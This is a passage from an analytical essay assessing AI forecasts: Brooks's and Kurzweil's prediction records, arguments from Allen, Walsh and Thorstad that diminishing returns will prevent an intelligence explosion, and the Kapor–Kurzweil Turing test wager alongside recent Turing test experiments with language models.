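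Brooks is proudest of his prediction that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers would already have published papers about it by 2018. He says this was the large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, and traces it to a 2017 paper. He admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea it would be language models. But language models are a form of deep learning, and Brooks explains in the same scorecard that they use the same kind of network with many more layers. A strict grader would not count the prediction as correct, and critics would probably have objected if Kurzweil had claimed it.

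The "no earlier than" form favours the sceptic, because such a prediction comes true if the event is late or never happens. In 2018 Brooks predicted that electric cars would reach 30 percent of US car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5 percent. In his mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks calls the prediction solid and also "probably wildly optimistic". He now thinks his dates for people on Mars are much too early, but he expects to mark them as "not wrong". The form carries some risk, since an event that comes early refutes the prediction, and Brooks made several of these predictions when company executives were promising much faster progress. He collected 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none had come true.

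Brooks's most disputed prediction is also about cars. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By the start of 2025, Waymo, a sister company of Google, was running a service in San Francisco that looked very much like one. That January, Brooks introduced a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like what he said would take longer but are not what people had expected. He did so because Waymo has remote staff who tell a car what to do when it gets stuck.

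Brooks has good evidence that remote help matters. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars requested human confirmation at so many dark traffic lights that a backlog formed and stationary cars blocked intersections. However, his prediction did not mention remote helpers, and most people in 2018 would have called a taxi with nobody at the wheel driverless. Brooks narrows the word "driverless" to avoid a failure, much as Kurzweil stretches "computer" to count a success. Brooks at least tells his readers what he is doing, and he has since loosened the definition to his own disadvantage. He had also predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the largest US cities before 2028, and in 2026 he agreed to count services with remote helpers. He still expects to be right, because Waymo operated in five cities in 2025 and planned to be in ten by the end of 2026,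 so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027.

In the 2026 update, Brooks settled seven predictions early, including that one. Two others were that before 2028 no robot would be able to give elderly people several kinds of physical help, and that none would be able to carry a parcel from a van into a house. He left 19 predictions open, with dates from 2030 onwards.

### From the past record to 2029

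The volunteers' scores are a reason to distrust Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level machine intelligence. The share of his predictions judged correct fell from 42 percent at ten years to 24 percent at twenty, and in 1999 the year 2029 was thirty years away. Some readers of the assessments suggested that he is usually right but about a decade early, which would move the date to 2039. Another possibility is that everything takes twice as long as he expects, which would move it to 2059. Most of his predictions for 2019 should be true by 2029 under the first theory and by 2039 under the second.

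But Kurzweil's overall score is weak evidence about AI, because it averages in predictions about clothing, roads and virtual reality. One reader argued in 2020 that Kurzweil had been too optimistic about hardware and biology but much better on software, and noted that speech recognition and translation had become good enough for ordinary conversation only in the previous few years. If that is right, we should take the 2029 forecast more seriously than the overall score suggests. The abilities of current AI systems are better evidence in any case, and Hassabis did not base his date of 2028 or 2029 on Kurzweil's record with other technologies.

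Kurzweil's record helps predict how he will grade his own forecasts. He has already said that his vision will have been "essentially correct" if a computer first passes the Turing test in 2033.

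## The charge of diminishing returns: Allen, Walsh and Thorstad

Kurzweil's past forecasts are a poor guide to what would happen after a machine matched human intelligence. Some critics accept that AI is improving and may overtake people, but they expect diminishing returns to slow that improvement before it becomes the intelligence explosion Good described.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves made this charge against Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), they argue that the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They call this the "complexity brake" and think it is slowing the study of human thought.

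AI Impacts broke their argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. To get the software, researchers must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or build something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science. Duplicating it would take more than a wiring diagram, just as a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not show how the bird flies. As for building from scratch, AI research had so far produced only narrow programs. AI Impacts found the support for these steps too thin to evaluate.

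Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (Kurzweil, 2011). He complained that Allen had cited only his 2001 essay and had apparently not read the book whose title he was mocking. Allen had objected that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law. Kurzweil compared it to the laws of thermodynamics, which predict how a gas behaves although nobody can predict the path of each molecule. He also argued that the brain repeats the same patterns many times, so there is much less to understand than the number of its connections suggests.

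The comparison with gases is weak because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the behaviour of its molecules, but nobody has derived Kurzweil's law from the behaviour of engineers. The doubling time for computing has also risen again since he stated the law. His point about repetition is better, though it helps only once somebody understands the pattern that repeats.

Allen and Greaves were probably right about neuroscience, which still has no detailed account of how the brain thinks. But AI researchers built systems from scratch instead, and the language models of 2026 are not narrow in the way the programs of 2011 were. The complexity brake would have to slow AI research itself to stop an intelligence explosion.

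### Walsh's six arguments

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, argues that a technological singularity may never come. He predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, and doubts only that machine intelligence will then grow exponentially. In a reply reprinted in *AI and the Singularity*, Roman Yampolskiy went through all six of Walsh's arguments and came to similar conclusions, but thought a singularity more likely than Walsh did.

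Walsh first argues that although computers are much faster than neurons, speed alone may not bring intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. But unlike the dog, the machine would already be as capable as a person before anyone sped it up, which is also Vinge's answer to Bringsjord. Walsh himself expects people to build such a machine.

Walsh then asks why human intelligence should be the tipping point. He argues that it is one point on a spectrum that also includes the cockroach and the mouse, and that after Copernicus and Darwin we should be wary of thinking ourselves special. The best answer is that human intelligence matters here simply because humans currently do the AI research. Once a program can do their job, a company can add researchers by running more copies. Walsh objects that a similar argument assumes people are clever enough to build a machine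 that can start the process. He is right that this assumption needs its own evidence. Even if a machine could do AI research, its improvements might soon dwindle.

Walsh's "meta-intelligence" argument, which he considers one of the strongest, is that being good at a task differs from being able to get better at it. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition by 2016, but recognising speech did not improve deep learning, so people had to do that. People also find it much easier to learn a task than to learn how to learn, and average scores on intelligence tests have risen only slowly over a century.

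This argument was stronger in 2016 than it is now. Improving a learning algorithm is itself a task, made up mostly of mathematics, programming and experiments, and current AI systems do some of each. The comparison with people is also misleading, because a program can edit a copy of its own code and test the result, which people can't do with their neurons.

In his diminishing-returns argument, Walsh imagines generations of machines that each improve by half as much as the one before. The total never more than doubles, as in the version of Yudkowsky's chain reaction that dies out. But shrinking gains do not always add up to a finite total. If the gains were ½, ⅓, ¼, ⅕ and so on, as fractions of the starting level, their sum would eventually pass any level, although reaching ten times the starting level would take more than 12,000 generations. Whether that is slow depends on how long a generation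 takes. We have to measure returns to know whether they diminish fast enough to prevent an explosion.

Walsh also suggests that intelligence may have a natural limit. He compares it to Dunbar's number, the limit on how many stable relationships a person can maintain, estimated from brain size at 100 to 250. He admits there is no reason to think human intelligence is close to its limit, but sees little reason to think the limit is far above us. His argument therefore supports uncertainty about where the limit is, but doesn't show that progress will stop early. People have also found ways around Dunbar's number, such as writing and laws, and now run organisations with millions of members.

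Finally, some problems are so hard that exponential progress barely helps. A program that checks every possible selection from a list must do twice as much work for each item added, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more items. No ordinary computer can solve certain other problems at all. But the same limits apply to people, who get by with approximate answers. A machine could be far better than people at science, business or war without solving any problem that is impossible in principle.

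### The growth that an explosion requires

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, developed the charge of diminishing returns into a systematic case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes only how fast they would improve afterwards.

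Thorstad attributes three claims to defenders of the singularity: the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate, the acceleration will be sustained, and it will continue until machines are so far ahead that humanity's fate depends on them. Most defenders imagine a machine at least a hundred or a thousand times as intelligent as a person.

Ordinary exponential growth may be too slow to produce a singularity. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes 20 years. Many defenders of the singularity hypothesis therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. In a model from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months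 and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Thorstad warns against extending such a curve. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion and growing more slowly.

Infinities like this one have also prompted a more radical objection, that no reading of the word "singularity" is tenable. Taken literally, the word refers to a point where some quantity becomes infinite, which happens in equations but probably never in nature. As a metaphor for very rapid change, it describes a forecast that the data do not favor over an S-curve. If neither reading is tenable, any forecast that uses the word is meaningless, and we should stop using it.

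The point about infinities proves little. The equation for water circling a drain gives an infinite speed at the centre. The water never reaches that speed, but it still speeds up as it nears the centre. Intelligence could likewise follow a hyperbolic curve for a while. The point about the data repeats Modis's objection, and data that fit two curves equally well refute neither. The word "singularity" is also not meaningless when a forecaster defines it, as Chalmers does.

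### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

Thorstad first argues that sustained hyperbolic growth is so unusual that we should think it improbable until somebody produces very strong evidence for it. That is a fair standard for anyone who predicts a thousandfold gain within months. But an event could fall well short of his definition of a singularity and still matter enormously. If machines did thirty years of research in three years and then slowed down, the singularity hypothesis would be false, but the world would still have very little time to adjust.

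His next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, where the fish in the shallows go first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, drug companies won approval in the United States for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they won approval for less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent, so each dollar bought about half as much growth. Moore's law continued from 1971 to 2014 only because companies put far more money and labour into research as its productivity fell eighteenfold.

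François Chollet, an AI researcher, had drawn a similar conclusion in *The Singularity is not coming*. He saw roughly linear progress in his own field and every other field he knew. He dismissed patent counts as evidence of exponential progress because they measure how many people work in a field.

Thorstad thinks machines would face the same difficulty, because ideas get harder to find no matter who is looking for them. He is probably right. But as he acknowledges, even models that predict explosive growth often assume this. The dispute is over whether the number of researchers can grow fast enough to compensate.

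His third reason is bottlenecks. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Self-improving machines would need new chips, factories and electricity, and one slow step would be enough to hold them back. However, a tenfold speed-up would still be dramatic, and the limit a bottleneck sets on the pace of research may be well above the present pace.

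Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates one such bottleneck, the time that experiments take. The agents search for improvements by testing one hypothesis after another. A perfectly intelligent agent always picks the best one available, while an ordinary agent does so 10 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random. If one hypothesis in a hundred is good, the ordinary agent finds a good one on about 11 percent of its tries, so the perfect agent is about nine times faster. The perfect agent is never more than ten times faster, however rare good hypotheses become. When each test took a hundred times longer, to represent physical experiments, even the perfect agent's time to finish rose from 9.4 units to 902.

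The ceiling of ten comes from the assumption that the ordinary agent chooses well 10 percent of the time. The agents also cannot invent a quicker test or run many tests at once, which is a large part of what clever experimenters do. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital work. This includes most AI experiments, which consist of running programs, although training a large model can take months.

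Thorstad's fourth reason is that growth faces physical limits. Chips are already hard to cool, a new chip factory costs billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Growth must eventually stop, but a distant limit does not slow it today. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows a great deal of intelligence for very little power. Better software can also make existing chips do more.

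The last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. In each, researchers used exponentially more computing power and got at best linear improvement. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad finds implausible.

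Thorstad invites defenders to name a measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially. But whether growth is exponential depends on the measure's scale. Chess programs, for example, gained rating points at a steady rate, but every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. Linear growth in the rating is therefore exponential growth in the odds. As Walsh observes, exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if we measure it on a logarithmic scale. METR's time horizons, which appeared after Thorstad's paper, have also grown exponentially.

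This weakens Thorstad's argument, but his opponents still have to show that better machines speed up AI research in proportion, which neither chess odds nor time horizons measure.

### His criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad also examines the two best-known philosophical arguments for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis, that design ability rises in step with intelligence, by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argues that Turing was only somewhat better at design, but designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important.

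Thorstad replies that the Turing example is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns will not diminish over many rounds of self-improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer, so intelligence is not the same as design ability. Turing's computers also designed nothing, so the example contains no chain of designers. These objections are convincing. Chalmers's thesis may still be true, but he gave little evidence for it.

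Bostrom offers more detail. He writes the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. An explosion follows if optimization power stays high while recalcitrance stays low.

Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers could simplify the first simulated brain to make it run faster, give a machine a library to read, or move it to better hardware. Thorstad agrees that all of this could happen but sees no reason to think the gains would last long enough. Bostrom also suggests that one clever insight might produce superintelligence in a single leap, or that a machine might pass a threshold of general reasoning and then improve rapidly. Thorstad answers that these suggestions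 restate the hypothesis without supporting it.

Bostrom's model of hyperbolic growth relies on history. He supposes that computers have doubled in capability every 18 months while people put a constant effort into improving them. Each doubling adds twice as many units as the one before, so with constant effort, recalcitrance must have halved each time. Now let the machine do the improving, so that effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, *I*. The rate of change is then proportional to *I*², and the solution is

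I(t) = I₀ / (1 − cI₀t)

where I₀ is the starting level and c is a constant. The value becomes infinite when t = 1/(cI₀).

Thorstad objects that effort was far from constant, because doubling chip capacity took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He concludes that recalcitrance in hardware has been rising. But Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per *unit* of improvement, and the eighteenfold rise is in effort per *doubling*. A capacity that doubles every two years grows about three-million-fold in 43 years. A doubling in 2014 therefore added about three million times as many units as one in 1971, for eighteen times the effort. Effort per unit had fallen by a factor of roughly 165,000, so hardware fits Bostrom's assumption fairly well.

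Thorstad's other objection does more damage. Bostrom needs *intelligence* to have kept pace with hardware, and he has not shown that it did.

### A simple model of research

Economists have a standard way to put these considerations together. Let A be the quality of AI software and R the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. It equals 1 if doubling the researchers doubles the pace, and is less than 1 if they get in one another's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If AI systems do all the research and R grows in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth then speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is less than β.

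In the two cases below, the first doubling of software quality takes one year and λ equals 1.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 1 year | 1 year |
| Second doubling | 0.7 years | 1.4 years |
| Third doubling | 0.5 years | 2 years |
| Fourth doubling | 0.35 years | 2.8 years |
| Total for ten doublings | 3.3 years | 75 years |

Ideas get harder to find whether β is 0.5 or 1.5. At 0.5, infinitely many doublings would still fit into about three and a half years if nothing else intervened. At 1.5, growth keeps slowing. The evidence about drugs, crops and chips shows only that β is greater than zero, so it does not rule out an explosion. To do that, critics have to show that β is greater than λ.

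Chip capacity grew at a steady rate, rising three-million-fold while research effort rose eighteenfold, so 18^λ must equal 3,000,000^β, which makes λ about five times β. Thorstad's main example of falling research productivity therefore meets the condition for explosive growth. No explosion followed because better chips did not add to the number of chip researchers. People still had to do most of the work, and their number grew slowly.

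His point about intelligence and computing power matters here. Suppose research effort grows more slowly than A, in proportion to A^s. Growth then speeds up only if sλ is greater than β. With the figures for chips, s would have to be more than about one fifth. If research ability grew only with the logarithm of A, growth would eventually slow down for any β above zero.

Nobody knows the corresponding figures for AI software precisely. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the ratio of λ to β, and an explosion needs a ratio above 1.

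Computing power complicates the estimate, because AI researchers need it for experiments. If ten times as many researchers share the same computers, most of them may have to wait. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. In their basic model, labour can replace it fairly easily, which leaves room for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. In a second model, where useful experiments have to grow with the size of the most advanced AI systems, labour cannot replace it, which largely rules out such an explosion. With only four companies in the data, it is hard to choose between the two models.

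### Evidence from 2026

By 2026, AI systems were doing enough AI research to allow a first test of the critics' charge. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May. These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude led.

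Walsh's meta-intelligence argument looks much weaker if these figures are roughly right. But Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, as we would expect if the bottleneck argument is right. If Claude finished its 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require removing half the work. The share of code matters less than it may seem, because researchers also have to choose questions, wait for experiments and interpret the results.

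The technologist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. If he is right, an AI system can write far more code without getting much better at the rest of a researcher's job. By contrast, a paper by more than twenty researchers, reported in September by the Brazilian magazine Exame, mentions tentative extrapolations suggesting that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. Those extrapolations depend on recent trends continuing, which the critics dispute.

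The absence of a twofold acceleration is not yet strong evidence against an explosion, because a feedback loop would have little effect while people still led three-quarters of the work. It would be much stronger evidence if Claude led 90 percent of the work and progress still went no faster. The same arithmetic would then allow a tenfold speed-up, and a company that saw none would have good reason to think that the difficulty of finding ideas was growing faster than its machines' ability to find them, or that a shortage of computing power was holding the machines back.

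## The Kapor–Kurzweil wager on the Turing test

Kurzweil has staked money on part of his forecast for 2029. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) contains the terms and a pair of essays explaining their reasons. The stakes total $20,000, which goes to the winner's charity. Kapor chose the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group he had helped to found, and Kurzweil chose the Kurzweil Foundation.

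Under the detailed rules, Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the test before the end of 2029, so "by 2029" includes that year.

### The rules

Turing did not fix how long judges should question the candidates or how skilled the judges should be. Kurzweil (2002) filled in these details in *A wager on the Turing test*. A three-person committee runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose the third. If they cannot agree, the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, appoints someone who can represent a middle position.

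For each trial, the committee picks three judges and three human "foils", who compete against one computer. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates for two hours by text message, which makes 24 hours of interviews per trial. All the candidates try to seem human, and any of them may invent a life story.

Judges, foils and committee members must all be human, which the rules define as a person whose intelligence has not been enhanced by a machine, whether an implant or an external computer. In 2002 this mainly excluded people with implants and foils who looked up their answers. It would also stop a judge from running the transcripts through detection software. The committee may have to decide whether the definition excludes people who have spent years thinking with the help of a chatbot. The computer can use any hardware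 and software but no living neurons.

Any committee member can call for a session before 2029 by raising the money for it, and whoever calls the session chooses the computer. The Foundation can refuse to hold more than two of these early sessions if they become too much work. The final session is due in 2029.

### What counts as a pass

The computer has to pass two tests in the same trial. In the first, each judge says whether each candidate is a human or a machine, and the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. In the second, each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as those of two of the three humans.

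A computer can fool two judges and still fail. Suppose its human rivals are called Rosa, Sam and Tess, and the judges reach these verdicts and ranks:

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | human, 2 | human, 2 | machine, 1 | 2 |
| Rosa | human, 4 | human, 3 | human, 4 | 4 |
| Sam | human, 3 | human, 4 | human, 3 | 3 |
| Tess | machine, 1 | machine, 1 | human, 2 | 1 |

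Judges 1 and 2 think Tess is the machine, so the computer passes the verdict test. But its median rank of 2 is better than Tess's and worse than Rosa's and Sam's, so it fails the ranking test and Kurzweil does not win.

The ranking test is usually harder than the verdict test. If every judge labels only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine, any computer that passes the ranking test also passes the verdict test. For the computer to fail the verdict test, at least two judges would have to rank it last, which would give it a median rank of 1. At most one last place would then be left for the humans, so they would all have higher medians and the computer would fail the ranking test too.

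A computer that imitated a human perfectly could still fail. If the judges could not tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would be as likely to finish in the top half as in the bottom half. Ties count in its favour, so it would pass a trial somewhat more than half the time. A session has at least three trials, and the rules do not specify how many the computer must pass. With even odds in each trial, it would pass at least one of three in seven sessions out of eight, but all three in only one out of eight. The committee should set the required number before the interviews start, since it could easily decide the bet.

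### Kapor's reasons

Kapor argues that a computer cannot impersonate a person without having lived as one. People have bodies and learn by acting on their surroundings. Their emotions shape what they can think, and they are conscious and can reflect on themselves. A computer has no sense organs or feelings, so in his view a smart, determined judge will expose it by asking about physical and emotional experiences.

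Kapor also objected to Kurzweil's plan to have the machine learn from scanned books. He argued that most of what people know about physical and emotional life is tacit, meaning they have never put it into words and perhaps could not. Few people have written down how they shift their weight when carrying a full bucket upstairs, for example. If such knowledge is not in books, a machine cannot get it by reading. Kapor granted that a machine might get a perfect score on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, or win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because both depend largely on recalling facts. IBM's Watson won *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

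Kapor also cited the "expert systems" of the 1980s, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. Investors funded them, but many of the companies building them failed when the programs did not work outside narrow domains. He suspected that people would stop comparing the brain to a computer, as they had dropped earlier comparisons, such as one to a telephone switchboard.

Kapor's argument from experience has a gap, because the test requires convincing text about being human, and people can write convincingly about experiences they have never had. A novelist who has never been to sea can describe a storm well enough to satisfy most readers. But a sailor who could question the novelist for two hours would be much harder to satisfy, so Kapor's argument is stronger for the bet's long interviews than for a short chat.

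### Kurzweil's reasons

Kurzweil divided the problem into hardware and software. To estimate the hardware needed, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 operations per connection per second, which gives 20 million billion operations per second. He expected ordinary silicon chips to reach this speed before 2020, and they did in 2012, when IBM's Sequoia began operating. His estimate may not match the computing capacity of a real brain.

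Kurzweil thought the software would come from reverse-engineering the brain. By his account, scientists had worked out about two dozen of its several hundred regions, and within 20 to 25 years scanners the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries to record the connections. He also used the argument from the genome that Horgan later attacked, though in 2002 he estimated the useful part at only 23 million bytes. Once engineers had copied the brain's design, they would educate the machine much as people educate a child, except that it could read all human literature and millions of web pages.

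Kurzweil replied in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002) that machines would have bodies too, in the real world or in virtual reality, and that engineers would reverse-engineer emotion as well. He agreed that expert systems were too limited but said that human intelligence depends mainly on recognising patterns. He answered the point about consciousness by saying that the test measures only performance. He called the point about tacit knowledge Kapor's most compelling, and answered that machines could learn by dealing with people directly and by watching them interact online.

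Kurzweil conceded that a machine would have to *surpass* human intelligence to pass a valid test, which makes his side of the wager harder to win. A human foil can talk about her real life, while the computer has to invent a life and keep the details consistent for hours. Kurzweil also claimed that no set of tricks simpler than human intelligence would let a machine pass a properly designed test.

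### The route that language models took

Machines eventually learned to converse through a method that neither Kapor nor Kurzweil described in his essay. Engineers train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and then usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers.

Kapor singled out learning from text as the approach that would fail, but it has produced machines that can discuss grief or a stubbed toe without having experienced either. Writers evidently record more of their tacit knowledge than he assumed, perhaps unintentionally. A good judge might still find gaps by asking about the physical world for two hours. If a machine loses in 2029 because it cannot describe a physical sensation, such as a wet jumper sticking to the elbows, Kapor will have been right for the reason he gave.

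Kurzweil's reasons have held up only partly. He was right that a machine could learn a great deal by reading, and that falling computing costs would matter, because training a language model takes an enormous amount of computation. His emphasis on pattern recognition also fits language models better than expert systems. But his argument about software depended on reverse-engineering the brain, which contributed little to language models. So even if one passes the test by his date, he will have been largely wrong about how a machine would do it.

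### The Eugene Goostman chatbot

Kurzweil had an early chance to claim victory on 8 June 2014, when the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had become the first program to pass the Turing test. In five-minute conversations, it posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and persuaded 33 percent of the judges that it was human.

The organisers took their pass mark from Turing's 1950 paper, where he predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, point out that Turing meant this as a forecast of how well machines would do by then, not as a standard for passing. They add that judges may have forgiven the chatbot's mistakes because it claimed to be a child.

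Integral Options (2014) observed that, on paper, Kurzweil seemed to have won his bet, but he did not accept the victory. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the chatbot lacking, posted a transcript, and expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed the test. This counts in his favour, since critics have often accused him of grading himself generously.

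The chatbot would have failed under the bet's rules anyway. It fooled only one judge in three, which is too few, and the bet's two-hour interviews are 24 times as long as the Reading conversations. However, the rules allow fictional histories, so the chatbot's invented childhood would have been permitted. A committee that dislikes this trick would have to rely on the judges to detect it.

### Jones and Bergen's experiments

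Language models have done far better than Goostman. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each judge exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for five minutes, and then say which was the person. A judge guessing at random would choose the machine in 50 percent of games.

The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human, instead of the real person, in 73 percent of games. The researchers had told the model to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When they told it only that it was taking part in a Turing test, the figure fell to 36 percent. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B scored 56 percent with the persona and 38 percent without it.

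The same experiment included two weaker systems for comparison. Judges picked GPT-4o, which did not get the persona, in 21 percent of games. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that judges picked ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that often turns the user's statements into questions, in 23 percent. The ELIZA result shows that the judges were not just guessing.

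The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited online. The students were slightly better at spotting the machines, perhaps because they could ask one another about the campus.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), published in a journal in May 2026, reports the study along with a longer version of the experiment. In the longer version, 205 people recruited online had fifteen minutes per game. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so the researchers used GPT-5, which judges picked as the human in 59 percent of games. That is lower than GPT-4.5's 73 percent, but it is hard to attribute the drop to the extra time because the model also changed. LLaMa, which took part in both versions, scored 56 percent each time, so tripling the length of the game seems to have made little difference to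 its score.

Most judges made small talk about daily life, opinions and feelings. They tended to trust a partner who made small typing errors, admitted not knowing things and answered directly without sounding too formal. Bergen told Dolan that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", which he doesn't think is the kind of intelligence Turing had in mind.

This challenges Kurzweil's claim that tricks cannot win. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona that uses slang and appears ignorant is a trick, and it roughly doubled the model's score. Kurzweil can answer that he meant a properly designed test, and that five minutes of small talk is not one. But then these results support his side of the bet less than the headline figure suggests.

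When people write the prompt, it is also unclear how much of the imitation is the model's own. Bergen observed that the models can appear human but seem less able to work out how to do so. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Finnish study, removed some of that human help by giving a language model the instructions that human participants received and having it write its own role prompt. The researchers added only a rule that its answers should be about as long as the human's. The study covers 36 games with about five questions each, and its title reports a pass. Who writes the prompt hardly matters for the bet, because the rules count any hardware and software as part of the computer.

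### A test without a time limit

Temtsin and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in the August 2026 revision of their paper. They tried to follow Turing's 1950 instructions as closely as possible, with no limit on the length of a game, and 36 of their 37 judges identified the machine. Temtsin's co-authors include Diane Proudfoot, the philosopher who criticised Kurzweil's promise of software immortality.

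Turing first described a game in which a man pretends to be a woman while a real woman tries to help the interrogator. He then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often when a machine took the man's place, rather than proposing a pass mark of 50 percent. Temtsin and colleagues therefore ran 37 games of each kind. Interrogators identified the man and the woman correctly in 16 of the games with a man, or 43 percent, so the men deceived them more than half the time. To pass, a machine would have had to do about as well as those men.

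The researchers also controlled the setting more tightly than an online study can. Participants at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand sat in separate rooms, with the interrogator at two laptops, and practised with the chat program beforehand. The researchers excluded people with a background in computer science or philosophy from the computer game, because Turing had said in 1952 that the interrogator should not be an expert on machines. Games against the computer averaged 14 minutes, and games between a man and a woman averaged 24.

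The paper suggests that short time limits may explain why earlier studies found that machines passed. Its own data do not support this very well, since game length did not significantly predict whether the interrogator was right. But interrogators made only one mistake in the games with a computer, so any effect of length would have been hard to detect.

The choice of machine is a more likely explanation. The researchers used GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 model, and told it to answer formally, in up to two sentences, with frequent human-style grammatical errors. Jones and Bergen's judges treated formality as a sign of a machine. Nobody has published a comparison using the Canterbury procedure with GPT-4.5 and a slangy persona, so the results do not really conflict.

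Temtsin and colleagues think their result may carry over to other language models because progress has become incremental. That is a weak basis, since a different model with a different prompt was judged human 73 percent of the time in another study. Temtsin and colleagues do show that a capable language model can fail the test badly when ordinary people can question it for as long as they want.

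### How the experiments compare with the bet

No published experiment has used interviews nearly as long as the bet's. The table shows how often people mistook the machine for the human, as a share of judges or games.

| Test | Judges | Time | Machine | Took machine for human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, 2014 | Event judges | 5 minutes | Eugene Goostman | 33% |
| Jones and Bergen | Students and online recruits | 5 minutes, shared by two candidates | GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
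| Jones and Bergen | Students and online recruits | 5 minutes, shared by two candidates | GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| Jones and Bergen, longer version | Online recruits | 15 minutes, shared by two candidates | GPT-5 with persona | 59% |
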